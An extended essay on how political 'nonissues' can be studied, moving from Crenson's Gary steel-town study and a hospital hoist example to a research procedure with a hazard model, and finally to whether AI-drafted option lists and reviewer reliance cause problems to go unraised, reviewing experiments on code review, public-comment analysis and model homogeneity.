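U.S. Steel presumably preferred not to pay for smoke control, and for many years it did not have to. This does not by itself show that the company had power, because it could have got what it wanted without causing the outcome. Bachrach and Baratz had already written in 1963 that it is a mistake to measure a person's power by how many of his desires he achieves.

The political philosopher Brian Barry put the point more exactly in a 1980 article, "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?". He defined luck as the chance of getting what you want if you do not try, and success as the chance of getting it if you do. The difference between them, which he called decisiveness, is what your own efforts add:

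success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose Gary had a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an ordinance if U.S. Steel stayed out of it, and a 95 per cent chance if the company fought. The company's luck would be 0.90 and its decisiveness 0.05. If the chances were 90 and 100 per cent, its decisiveness would be 0.10. Gary's history would look the same in both cases, because the company hardly tried. A long silence is therefore evidence that U.S. Steel had a great deal of luck, but almost no evidence of how much its efforts could have added.

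Keith Dowding, in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), developed this into an objection to much of the literature on hidden power. He calls some groups "systematically lucky" because their position in society means they regularly get what they want without having to act. A mayor who wants to be re-elected needs people to have jobs, so he looks after the main employer for his own reasons. Dowding also warned against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if one group is powerless, some other group must have made it so. Residents may fail to organize simply because each leaves it to the others.

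Crenson can reply that U.S. Steel's luck may itself have come from what people thought it could do. If officials left smoke alone because they expected the company to retaliate, then the 90 per cent was high because they believed the company would be decisive in a fight. The company would then resemble a shopkeeper whom nobody robs because he is known to be a good shot, rather than because the town is honest. It would be strange to call this mere luck, since a weaker company would not have had it.

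So it matters what Gary's officials expected. If U.S. Steel had been unable to retaliate or lobby, but would still have closed an unprofitable mill, officials who feared retaliation would have felt free to act, while those who feared for the mill's profits would still have said nothing. Greer found that on water pollution, City Hall mostly feared that the cost of controls might lead the company to leave. That is closer to Dowding's systematic luck than to intimidation, but it is not a pure case of systematic luck, because leaving would have been the company's choice and it might have been able to afford to stay.

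### Who is responsible?

The argument over words has lasted so long partly because people want to use them to assign responsibility. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue by Hayward and Lukes, Lukes says that one reason to locate power is to assign responsibility for its effects. He therefore reserves the word "power" for agents, including companies and other groups, who could have made a difference by acting otherwise.

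Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, thinks this leaves out too much. Both use the example of housing in older American cities, where poor and black residents have long had worse access to decent homes. A landlord who refuses black tenants is easy to identify, but much of the pattern comes from many lenders, buyers and planners who pursue their own interests and could not control the overall result. Hayward argues that if such constraints are unequal and people could change them, those who study power should criticize them even when there is no culprit.

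Gary's smoke could have gone undiscussed for years even if everyone involved behaved reasonably, given what the others were doing. Steelworkers needed wages, officials needed votes, Indiana needed to keep its industry from moving to other states, and U.S. Steel had competitors.

A researcher can detect a nonissue by comparing Gary with places that did raise the same problem, without knowing anything about U.S. Steel's motives. To blame the company for the silence, one must also show that its position kept people quiet, that it could have done something about this without unreasonable sacrifice, and that its executives knew this or could have found out. By this standard, the case is fairly good for the years when the executives nodded at activists and did nothing, and weak for the years before.

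Whether U.S. Steel was to blame for the smoke is a separate question from whether it had power over Gary, and an easier one. Its mill produced the smoke, whether or not residents objected.

Hayward and Lukes agree that there is also a political kind of responsibility, which several parties can share without any of them being at fault. It concerns the future as well as the past, and falls on whoever is in a position to change things. In Gary in 1955, that may have been the state or federal government. A rule that applied to every steel mill would have given U.S. Steel less reason to leave Gary for a more tolerant town, and residents could have asked for cleaner air without wondering whether they would drive the mill away.

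## How can the study be turned into a general procedure?

A researcher can use Crenson's method to study any problem that many places share but only some discuss. Nurses, for example, often hurt their backs lifting patients by hand. In a hypothetical case, some hospitals have argued for years about buying mechanical hoists, while others with just as many injured nurses have never raised the subject. Many of the silent hospitals belong to a chain with a reputation for closing wards that overspend, and somebody suspects that this reputation keeps the nurses quiet.

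With some corrections for the weaknesses of the Gary comparison, Crenson's study suggests six steps for checking the suspicion:

1. Document the problem with evidence that would exist even if nobody had ever raised it, such as records of sick leave. This makes it a *candidate issue*, a problem that people could have raised.
2. Find hospitals that have the problem to a similar degree, whether or not anyone there talks about it.
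3. Date the issue's emergence in each hospital from the first recorded request for a decision about hoists. A purchase may come much later, as Hammond's ordinance did.
4. Check whether the silent hospitals have milder injuries or a different kind of staff, such as young nurses who do not expect to stay long.
5. Trace how the silence came about where it lasted. Look for proposals that somebody drafted and dropped, and ask why.
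6. Test the explanation on many more hospitals, choosing them before finding out which ones have discussed hoists.

If some hospitals are still unexpectedly silent after the fourth step, the researcher has found a nonissue. They need the fifth and sixth steps to find out whether the chain's reputation is responsible.

### Evidence that does not come from complaints

The first step is difficult because official records of a problem often exist only where people have complained about it. Residents of Avalon, near Pittsburgh, lived with fumes from the Shenango Coke Works. It took decades of their queries and complaints to get officials to monitor some of the pollutants, and to get a study of the risks, which ran from 2005 to 2008 (Undark, 2020). If another town had an equally dirty coke works but its residents kept quiet, it might have no monitors and no study. A researcher relying on official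 measurements would then conclude that the town had no problem and drop it from the comparison, even though it is the kind of town the researcher is looking for.

The hospitals present the same difficulty. Compensation claims for back injuries may not be independent evidence, because a nurse who is afraid to ask for a hoist may also be afraid to file a claim. Sick leave is better evidence, because a nurse who cannot stand up will stay at home whatever she tells her manager about the cause. The researcher could also estimate injuries from the number of patients who cannot get out of bed and the number of nurses on duty to lift them. Similarly, the researcher could estimate a coke works' emissions from the amount of coke it produces.

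It also matters who does the measuring. In 1979 a member of the British Parliament asked whether people living or working near the brickworks in Bedfordshire were in danger of fluorosis, a disease caused by too much fluoride. The minister answered, in Hansard's *Fluorosis Bedfordshire*, that the London Brick Company was responsible for preventing such hazards and had begun a survey of its works at the urging of the Health and Safety Executive. The Executive was satisfied with the sampling, but the company was collecting the evidence about its own pollution.

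*The triumph of material interests* (Blowers, 1984) cites a 1979 assessment that consultants wrote for the county council, a 1980 government study of air pollution in the brickfields, and the brick company's response to the consultants. If sources with such different interests agree about how dirty the air is, a researcher can be fairly confident that the problem is real.

### Which silent places to include

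Polsby complained that an infinite number of things fail to happen. Researchers who study revolutions and wars have the same problem, because most countries in most years have neither. Theda Skocpol, in her 1979 study of social revolutions, did not explain why the United States had no revolution in 1900. Few people would say she should have, but it is not obvious what rule justifies leaving it out.

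In 2004, James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed a general procedure, which they called the possibility principle. *Appendix F*, a guide to choosing negative cases (places where the outcome did not occur), quotes their advice that "only cases where the outcome of interest is possible should be included". Under their first rule, a case is relevant if at least one of the suspected causes is present and favours the outcome. Under their second, which overrides the first, a case is irrelevant if some condition is already known to rule the outcome out.

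Under these rules, the comparison includes a hospital with many injured nurses even if nobody there has mentioned hoists, but excludes a clinic whose patients can all walk, because its nurses don't need to lift anyone.

Applied carelessly, however, the principle would exclude the cases where suppression is most complete. Suppose the hospital chain dismisses anyone who mentions equipment, so effectively that no nurse in its hospitals could raise the subject. A literal reading of the second rule would then remove every hospital in the chain. To avoid this, the researcher has to ask whether the issue could have arisen *without the suspected suppressor*. A hospital qualifies if it has the problem, staff who could notice it, and somebody they could ask to deal with it.

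*Appendix F* also points out that the principle suits theories about conditions that are either present or absent better than theories about probabilities. A hospital with two back injuries a year could have an argument about hoists, but it probably won't. Any minimum number of injuries a hospital must have to be included will be somewhat arbitrary, so a careful researcher would try several minimums and see whether the conclusion changes.

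Starting from the problem has a practical advantage over starting from protests. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, notes that advice on choosing pairs of cases usually assumes researchers already know the full set of cases. This is often false for protests and social movements, because nobody has a complete list of them, let alone of the ones that never formed. But a researcher can list every city with a steel mill or every licensed hospital, including those where nobody protested.

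Some silent places will have no close match. Comparative researchers who look for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome are usually advised to study a negative case closely only if it contradicts the analysis or resembles a positive case. *Negative Case Selection* argues for studying a wider range of negative cases, which seems right for nonissues. A hospital with no close match may still employ a nurse who remembers writing a proposal for hoists and throwing it away, and her reason for throwing it away is useful evidence even without a comparison.

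### The chance that an issue emerges in a given year

For the sixth step, the researcher needs a way to combine hospitals that raised the issue early, late and not at all. A standard approach is to model the chance that it emerges in any one year. Let h be the chance that somebody in a hospital raises the issue this year, given that nobody there has raised it before:

log[h / (1 − h)] = a + bV + cR − dS

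The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Writing the chance h in this form keeps it between 0 and 1, whatever numbers go into the right side.

V is the severity of the problem, such as the number of back injuries per hundred nurses. R is the resources that help nurses raise an issue, such as an active union branch or committee experience. Both are measured relative to the average, so an average hospital scores 0 on each. S is the suspected suppressor, which is 1 in hospitals that belong to the chain and 0 elsewhere.

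The constant a sets the yearly chance that the issue emerges in an average hospital outside the chain. It can vary by year to allow for events that affect every hospital, such as a newspaper investigation of nurses' injuries. The researcher estimates the weights b, c and d from the data. The weights b and c will be positive if worse injuries and more resources make the issue more likely to emerge. The weight d will be positive if belonging to the chain makes the issue less likely to emerge, and about 0 if the chain makes no difference.

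If h is 10 per cent a year in an average hospital outside the chain and d is 1.5, an average hospital inside the chain has a chance of about 2.4 per cent a year. After 20 years, about 12 per cent of the hospitals outside the chain and about 61 per cent of those inside it will still be silent.

Even with such a powerful suppressor, we could not be sure why any particular hospital was silent. If 12 per cent of hospitals stay silent without the chain's influence, and the chain never provokes anyone into speaking who would otherwise have kept quiet, then about 12 of every 61 silent hospitals in the chain, or one in five, would have stayed silent anyway. The model can show that a suppressor operates across many places, but we need the fifth step to show that it operated in a particular hospital.

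#### Places that never raise the issue

Some hospitals will still not have raised the issue when the records end. The model includes them as hospitals where the issue did not emerge in any year on record. Leaving them out, or recording them as having raised it in the final year, would be a mistake.

If h is the same every year, the probability that a hospital first raises the issue in year T is

(1 − h)^(T−1) × h

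because it must stay silent for T − 1 years and then speak. The probability that it is still silent after N years is

(1 − h)^N

If h changes from year to year, the researcher multiplies the separate yearly chances instead. The best estimates of a, b, c and d are the values that make the whole set of observed dates and silences most probable. Statisticians call the unfinished silences "censored", a term that does not imply suppression here.

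Leaving out the hospitals that did not raise the issue within 20 years would hide most of the effect. In the example above, the hospitals that did raise it took an average of about 7 years outside the chain and nearly 10 years inside it. Someone who looked only at these would think the chain caused a delay of two or three years, when it had cut the yearly chance of raising the issue by three quarters. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago has this limitation, since both cities eventually acted. A comparison of 50 steel towns would have to include the towns that never acted.

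The researcher must also decide when to start counting. A hospital that opened in 1990 should not be counted as silent about nurses' back injuries in 1985. If a hospital closes, or buys hoists without discussion because its insurer requires them, it leaves the count at that point without having raised the issue. If the surviving minutes begin in 1995, a hospital that argued about hoists in 1988 will wrongly appear never to have raised the issue.

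#### When the suppressor works through something else

Resources (R) need particular care because the chain may itself reduce them. It might, for example, hire mostly temporary staff, who seldom join a union or sit on a committee. If the model then compares hospitals with equal resources, d leaves out this part of the chain's influence and understates the total. The equivalent mistake with a steel town would be to compare it only with towns that have equally few independent lawyers and doctors, when the company's dominance is the reason there are so few. Estimating the model both with and without R is sensible, because the gap between the two results gives a rough idea of how much the suppressor may do by weakening the people who might have spoken.

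A suppressor's effect may also depend on the setting, as with industry's reputation and strong parties in Crenson's survey. For hospitals, the researcher can allow for this by adding a term that multiplies S by the union's strength.

### Four kinds of silence

Nurses may say nothing about hoists for at least four reasons, each of which leaves different evidence, but the model does not distinguish between them.

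| Why nobody raises the problem | What a researcher should find |
|---|---|
| It is absent | Few injuries, even in measurements that do not depend on complaints |
| Somebody has already solved it | Injuries that fell after a particular change, such as the arrival of hoists |
| People know about it but rank it low | Staff who discuss the injuries freely, and want other things more even when asking for hoists would cost them nothing |
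| Something suppresses it | Staff who wanted to raise it and held back, such as the writers of abandoned proposals, and who speak up once the risk is gone |

A hospital that has solved its injury problem can look like one that never had it, because both have few injuries today. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at old injury figures and old minutes. A problem can also be solved only on paper. If a hospital owns hoists but keeps them in a locked room two floors away, nurses will go on hurting their backs, while managers may sincerely believe that the problem was solved years ago.

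The hardest task is to tell whether an issue never arose because people gave it low priority or because it was suppressed. Wolfinger notes that Bachrach and Baratz thought direct questions would be of little use, because people might be unaware of what had happened, want to conceal it, or be too preoccupied with having lost.

One alternative is to lower the risk of speaking without changing people's priorities. The researcher could ask nurses to vote anonymously on how to spend the hospital's equipment budget. If they rank hoists near the top but never mention them at staff meetings, something about the meetings is keeping them quiet. If they prefer better parking both at meetings and in the vote, low priority is the better explanation. The vote is not conclusive, since nurses who have given up on hoists may vote for something they think they can get.

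Another technique, the list experiment, lets people admit to something without being identified. The researcher gives half the nurses a list of four harmless statements and asks only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement: "I have held back a safety complaint because of how management might react." If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30 per cent of the nurses have probably held back a complaint, although nobody can tell which ones.

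Schumaker (1991), in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, measured preferences more directly. He studied 29 issues in Lawrence, Kansas, in the 1980s, deliberately including routine matters and nonissues as well as major controversies. He used interviews and surveys to find out what citizens, officials and economic elites each wanted, and compared this with what the city did. He estimated that elected representatives and citizens had more influence than economic elites. Better-off groups usually prevailed over worse-off ones, though he thought there were arguably legitimate reasons for this.

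Crenson compared one issue across many cities, while Schumaker compared many issues within one city. Schumaker's design holds the city's size, history and party system constant, as the comparison of air with water did in Gary. He also asked citizens what they wanted, so he had evidence of their preferences even on issues that caused no public fight. The weakness is that issues differ from one another even more than cities do. For example, disputes over a shopping mall and over home births have little in common beyond involving the same city council.

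Some silences do not fit the table because people have a problem and don't know it, as is often the case with air pollution. In *Science, citizens, and air pollution*, Kenis studied how air pollution became a political issue in Antwerp and London after decades of relative silence. She argues that because polluted air is largely invisible, citizens who want to put it on the public agenda cannot avoid using science. Neither city is a company town, so a long silence about dirty air evidently does not require a dominant employer.

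Whether such ignorance counts as suppression depends on its cause. The hospital's managers helped to prevent a demand from forming if they had the injury figures and didn't release them. But if nobody had ever added up the figures, that alone may explain the silence.

### Silence in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is the best-known attempt to use a community's history to explain why its people did not voice their grievances. It concerns a poor coal-mining valley in parts of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British company owned much of the land and the minerals beneath it. Gaventa asked why people living with such obvious inequality seemed to accept it, and under what conditions they began to rebel.

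Gaventa followed one valley over several generations rather than looking for a matching valley with a different owner. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) recalls concluding that the answer lay in how power relationships had developed there, especially corporate control of the land. Over time these relationships let some issues and voices into politics and kept others out. At the extreme, people came to accept an unjust situation and even to defend it.

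This adds a great deal to the fifth step. Crenson could show that pollution was not an issue in Gary in years when it was in East Chicago, but he said much less about how Gary's residents had learned to keep quiet. A history can show whether people once made demands and stopped after losing, which would be hard to explain if they had never cared. But with only one valley it is hard to tell which parts of that history mattered, because another mining valley might have had the same defeats and gone on protesting.

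The political scientist James Scott raised a different objection in 1990. He thought Gaventa might have underestimated how much people were resisting, because they hid their resistance from researchers as well as from the powerful. Scott believed that no system of power can secure complete consent. He would rather ask why people with so little power so often act as if they could change their situation.

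Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of his book, and the valley's later history gives it some support. Two community organizations grew out of small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled. They campaigned against destructive mining and unequal taxation, and both eventually spread across their states. Yet in 2016 about 80 per cent of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump. Gaventa argues that people who look only at presidential elections will miss the local organizing happening at the same time.

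A researcher therefore has to look for an issue in more than one place before calling people silent. Hoists may never appear in the minutes of a hospital's board, even though nurses complain about their backs every week in a private chat group. The issue has still not emerged, but the complaints would be strong evidence that the nurses care.

Both organizations also began, unusually, with research by activists, who documented how unequal land ownership was and then used their findings to mobilize others. Documenting a problem can therefore create the issue the researcher hoped to observe. A researcher who publishes injury figures for every hospital may hear the first demands for hoists the following week. It would be wrong to hide the figures from injured nurses to keep the study clean, so it is better to finish dating the issue's emergence from older records and stop counting demands on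 the day of publication.

Most of the valley's mining jobs have since gone, but Gaventa and Schwartzman, in *Power and Just Transitions*, found that old forms of power remained there while new ones emerged. Ownership of the minerals passed from British to American and then, apparently, to Chinese hands, and outsiders still owned them after the jobs had gone. The valley therefore doesn't cleanly show what happens when a dominant employer disappears. In Gary, U.S. Steel's power as an employer is hard to distinguish from its power over land, so a study of many places should measure the two separately.

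### When a company's hold weakens

The Bedfordshire brickfields show more clearly than Gary or the Appalachian valley how a suspected suppressor's strength can vary over time. *Business, State and Environment* (Crabtree, 1998) summarizes Andrew Blowers's research on how the brick company responded to its environmental opponents over a long period. Like Crenson, Blowers found that a large polluter had a great deal of control over the political process, partly by keeping matters off the agenda. But he also found that the company was more powerful when the economy was weak than when it was strong.

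The reason appears to be that a threat to withdraw investment or cut jobs is more frightening when work is scarce. This fits the earlier calculation about a household in Gary. In the model, S would rise and fall with local unemployment instead of being fixed at 0 or 1. The researcher could then compare the same town in good and bad years, when its geography, housing and most of its residents are unchanged.

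However, prosperity may also make people care more about clean air, whoever is polluting it, because their jobs are secure. To tell the two effects apart, the researcher could compare complaints about the brickworks with complaints about something unconnected with the company, such as traffic fumes. If both rise in good years, people are probably just giving the environment a higher priority. The company's hold is more likely to have weakened if complaints about the brickworks rise much more than complaints about traffic.

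The same question arises at the Shenango Coke Works. Its workforce fell from more than 500 to about 160, which did little to clean the air, while people nearby became more aware of the pollution's possible effects on their health. They may have found it easier to object to a plant that employed fewer of their neighbours. But Undark notes that communities around the country were becoming more aware of pollution at the time, so the job losses may have played no part.

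### Advantages that exist everywhere

All of these comparisons need a suppressor that is stronger in some places or at some times than in others. In *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making* (1980), Stone argued that lasting features of the social and economic system can incline officials towards some interests and away from others, a kind of power that ideas such as nondecisions and anticipated reactions leave unexplained. If this inclination were equally strong in every American city, comparing American cities could not detect it, however many were included.

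Suppose that no hospital has ever discussed hoists, because every hospital's managers worry about money and every nurse knows it. The nurses' injuries would not count as a nonissue, since there would be no comparable hospital where somebody had raised them. The researcher would have to use a less similar comparison, perhaps warehouses where workers lifted similar weights and demanded machinery to do it. But warehouses differ from hospitals in far more ways than hospitals differ from each other, so it would be much harder to tell which difference had kept the nurses quiet.

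## Could AI-drafted options keep issues from arising, and what do experiments show?

Suppose a city's public works department must choose its priorities for next year. In the past, staff spent several days reading the complaint log and arguing about what to put forward. This year the director asks an AI system for five priorities. It suggests resurfacing the main roads, replacing old street lights, repairing pavements near schools, cutting the fleet's fuel costs and putting permit applications online. The staff discuss them, drop the last one and send the rest to the city council.

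The complaint log also contains 43 reports of flooding on one low-lying street, where the storm drain overflows several times a year and water gets into basements. Residents have reported each flood, but nobody has publicly asked the city to decide whether to rebuild the drain. Like the nurses' back injuries, the flooding is a candidate issue that has not yet emerged.

The director's five priorities are an *AI-drafted option set*, a list of problems or courses of action that an AI system writes and people then choose from. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) describes decision-makers in several fields who already ask AI systems for issues to discuss, or for drafts that they then check. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) count at least seven US federal agencies that report using AI tools to help analyse public comments.

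### How the drain can drop out

The draft may omit the issue. If the director did not give the system the complaint log, the list can only reflect what cities generally worry about. Giving it the log helps, but the system can still easily miss 43 entries among several thousand. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarizing 1,000 opinions represented minority opinions less well than the rest. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes how models use long texts unevenly and can neglect the middle.

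A model writes each item in a list using the earlier ones as input, so an early idea can also influence the rest. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of fitness products, where an early idea with progress tracking may lead to more of the same. Similarly, a list that starts with road surfaces may continue with pavements and street lights and never include what is underneath them.

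Staff may also stop searching once they have a list. If they already have five reasonable priorities and a meeting to prepare for, nobody needs to open the log to find something to propose, as somebody would have had to without the list. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives a hypothetical example in which a radiologist confirms a suspicious spot that an AI system has flagged, feels satisfied, and misses a second abnormality in the other breast.

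The drain could also appear on the list in words that make it look minor. If the draft mentions "localized drainage maintenance" as part of resurfacing the roads, councillors are unlikely to ask about basements. The choice of measure can also make a problem look minor. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for instance by turning need into a predicted cost. If a system ranks drains by the predicted cost of flood damage, a street of cheap houses will rank below a street of expensive ones, even if their basements take in the same amount of water.

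Finally, many departments may receive much the same list. If fifty cities ask similar systems the same question, all fifty lists could leave out drains like this one. A researcher would then have no city where the issue arose, as air pollution did in East Chicago, to compare with the others.

### How this differs from Gary

In Crenson's account, people in Gary kept quiet about smoke because they expected U.S. Steel to object. Nobody in the public works department expects the AI system to object, since it won't have to pay for the drain and has no jobs to move elsewhere. An engineer who would gladly rebuild the drain doesn't mention it because she is looking at the list and hasn't thought of it. This kind of silence doesn't require anticipated reactions, so a researcher who looks only for fear will miss it.

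It can still be a nondecision, because merely failing to act can count as one. It is less clear that anyone has exercised power, because an AI system with no stake in the result doesn't easily fit Lukes's idea of an agent. But the people around the system may have a stake.

Suppose the director knows about the drain and would rather not spend $4 million on it. He can ask the system for "five low-cost improvements that residents will notice", which rules out an expensive underground pipe, and then present the answer as the computer's. The system's developer probably does not care about the drain, but it might care whether cities discuss how much water its data centres use. And if the director is visibly pleased with his list, an engineer who remembers the drain may decide not to mention it. The engineer would then be anticipating the director's reaction, much as people in Gary anticipated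 U.S. Steel's.

These possibilities predict different things:

| Why the problem is missing | Which problems go missing | What would bring them back | What staff say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a stake, and the draft is just incomplete | Rare, local or poorly documented ones | Giving the system the log, or asking for a longer list | They had not thought of it |
| The person writing the prompt has a stake | Ones that would cost or embarrass that person | Letting somebody else write the prompt | They had not thought of it, or had not seen the prompt |
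| The developer has a stake | Ones that affect the developer's business, in every city that uses the system | Using another developer's system | They had not thought of it |
| Staff fear the director | Ones the director is known to dislike | An anonymous vote | They knew and held back |

Knowing who benefits is not enough to infer a motive. Spangher and colleagues checked how often models and members of the public took the same side when they commented on the same point of a proposed federal rule. Most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, agreed with 68 per cent of the government commenters' claims and 38 per cent of the unions'. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with 68 per cent of industry's claims and 61 per cent of the unions'.

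The researchers partly attribute this to models defaulting to the procedural and economic arguments that government and industry also use. If so, a union's concerns could do badly in AI drafts without anyone intending it. Industry would then be what Dowding calls lucky, because it would benefit without having to act.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to worry about the same problem on a larger scale than one flooded street. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on their taxes, labour and cooperation, and that AI could gradually weaken this dependence. In one of their scenarios, politicians still officially make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Elections and public consultations continue but have less and less effect. Missing issues would be especially hard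 to correct in such a state, because voters can punish a council for rejecting a new drain but are much less likely to notice that no one raised the idea.

### Do people stop searching once they have a draft?

The experiment that comes closest to measuring Crenson's outcome, problems that nobody raises, is a study of code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in short programs and asked 29 developers to review them. The developers did some reviews without help, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this complete review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

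Developers without help found a median of half the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also ended up with half, although that review already contained 42 per cent of them on average. If they had kept everything useful in the draft and then searched for the rest as well as the unaided developers did, they would have found about

0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71

or 71 per cent. Instead, they seem to have found only about one in seven of the problems that GPT-4 had missed. This calculation is rough, because it mixes an average with a median, and because the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too.

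Judging by their comments, the developers who started from GPT-4's review looked at less of the code. Together they commented on 371 different lines, mostly ones that GPT-4 had already pointed to, while the unaided reviewers commented on 484. The aided reviewers reported more problems, about 12 per review against 8, but two outside developers rated the additional problems GPT-4 raised as less serious than the planted ones. The aided reviewers were as confident in their reviews as the unaided ones, so they had no sign that they had missed anything.

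The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and GPT-4 is far behind the systems of late 2026. A current system would miss fewer problems, and developers who received the complete review usually reported everything in it. The result is more useful as evidence of what people do about problems a draft leaves out.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automatic review only after they have submitted their own comments. Reviewers may not like this order. In a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, developers tried one tool that gave them an AI review at the start and another that they could consult when they wanted. According to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not count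 the problems they missed with each tool.

Developers do notice some omissions. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent difficulty was incomplete AI review comments, which 54 per cent said occurred at least half the time. About a third said that incorrect comments could result from the system lacking unwritten knowledge about the project. In the city department, the equivalent might be a foreman's knowledge of which drains his crew has to clear after every storm. But a survey can only count omissions that people noticed, and the drain's omission matters for Crenson's purposes because nobody noticed it.

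In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users checked an AI's analysis of how to increase sales. The AI had considered only spending levels the company had already tried, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than in the past. Every participant missed this, although noticing it required no technical skill. The researchers suggested, as one explanation, that people struggle to imagine what the AI could have done instead.

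*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) supports that explanation. In an experiment with 48 people, participants rarely considered alternatives to the path an AI agent had taken through a data analysis. They relied on the agent less when the screen showed paths the agent had not taken. Both studies are about options that people failed to consider, which is fairly close to Crenson's outcome. However, they tested individuals on set tasks and did not follow what an organization later discussed.

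### What do AI drafts leave out?

To find out what an AI draft omits, a researcher needs a record of the points people raise on their own. Spangher and colleagues used public comments on rules proposed by US agencies. They asked five models how 558 sets of proposals should change, and compared the answers with 43,371 points from the comments. GPT-5 made 38 per cent of the commenters' points, so an official who read only its answers would have missed the rest.

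The models' answers covered between 78 and 99 per cent of the provisions in a typical proposal, depending on the model, while the public concentrated on fewer than half. But the models' points were more general. Arguments from experience made up 5.8 per cent of the public's points and 0.8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. About three quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models'. People know about water in the basement from experience, so a model that has only official documents to work from might leave out that kind of problem.

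Changing the prompt can recover some of the missing points. When the researchers had GPT-5 answer as seven kinds of commenter in turn, including a labour union and an affected individual, it made 60 per cent of the public's points instead of 38. This was mostly because it wrote several times as much, so a director who asks for only five priorities rules out this remedy.

This study measured problems that models failed to raise when working alone. It doesn't show whether officials who read the models' answers would also have failed to raise them. An official with 20 years' experience of mine safety, for example, might raise it even if the model didn't.

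Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, made a similar comparison for scientific papers. They had three AI systems review 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each making at most five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists judged those criticisms and those of the journals' human reviewers. Together, the three systems raised only 46 per cent of the human reviewers' criticisms, though they commented on most of the same parts of the papers.

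Of the systems' criticisms, 26 per cent were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of these to be correct. A department that relied on AI drafts might similarly leave the drain off its list but add a corroded footbridge that nobody had reported. Human reviewers also missed a lot. On average, one person's review contained only about a quarter of the criticisms in another's. Staff might likewise have left the drain off in the years when they wrote the list themselves.

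### When AI help brings up more problems

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible effects of two AI products. Teams with an AI assistant listed 48 per cent more effects for a chatbot companion and 22 per cent more for a system that allocates kidneys to patients. These effects were problems and benefits that people raised, so the result is relevant to Crenson's outcome, which is whether an issue arises. It suggests that AI can make issues less likely to go unraised.

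The teams used the assistant very differently from the director. It offered ideas only when asked, and most teams thought of their own first, then turned to it when they were stuck or running out of time. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. In the code review experiment, developers started with the AI's list. This difference in order may explain why the teams came up with more ideas when they had AI help while the developers found no more of the planted problems, but the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

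Govers and colleagues noticed that people and the assistant tended to raise different risks. People's were more often about whole systems and long periods, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or could not do. One participant said that the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions under time pressure. A department that consults an AI system the afternoon before a council meeting may therefore benefit less than these teams did.

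*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports a more mixed result for 71 people who tried to make AI systems misbehave. AI suggestions led them to try more approaches, but the range of failures they found hardly increased. This study, too, measured problems that were found, and its result is a reason not to treat more varied activity as evidence that fewer problems are going unnoticed.

### Can wording make a problem look minor?

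The clearest evidence on this comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the mammograms. On those mammograms, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

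If an official-looking suggestion can change how a radiologist rates a mammogram in front of her, a dismissive phrase could probably change how a councillor rates a drain he has never seen. But the experiment only measured how radiologists chose among options. They had to rate every mammogram, so it couldn't test whether a suggestion can keep an issue from being raised at all.

The same is true of *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which found that people's choices became less distinctive and less diverse when they used AI agents. The agents picked from lists of 150 items that the researchers had drawn up. Such a study can show that everyone ends up choosing street lights, but not that the drain was missing from the list.

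### Does everyone get the same list?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also very similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

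Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score highly even if their ideas are different. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness seems to be real. But Jiang and colleagues collected no answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

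Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and about 80 per cent of the 750 answers included a river. The other ideas varied, and included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

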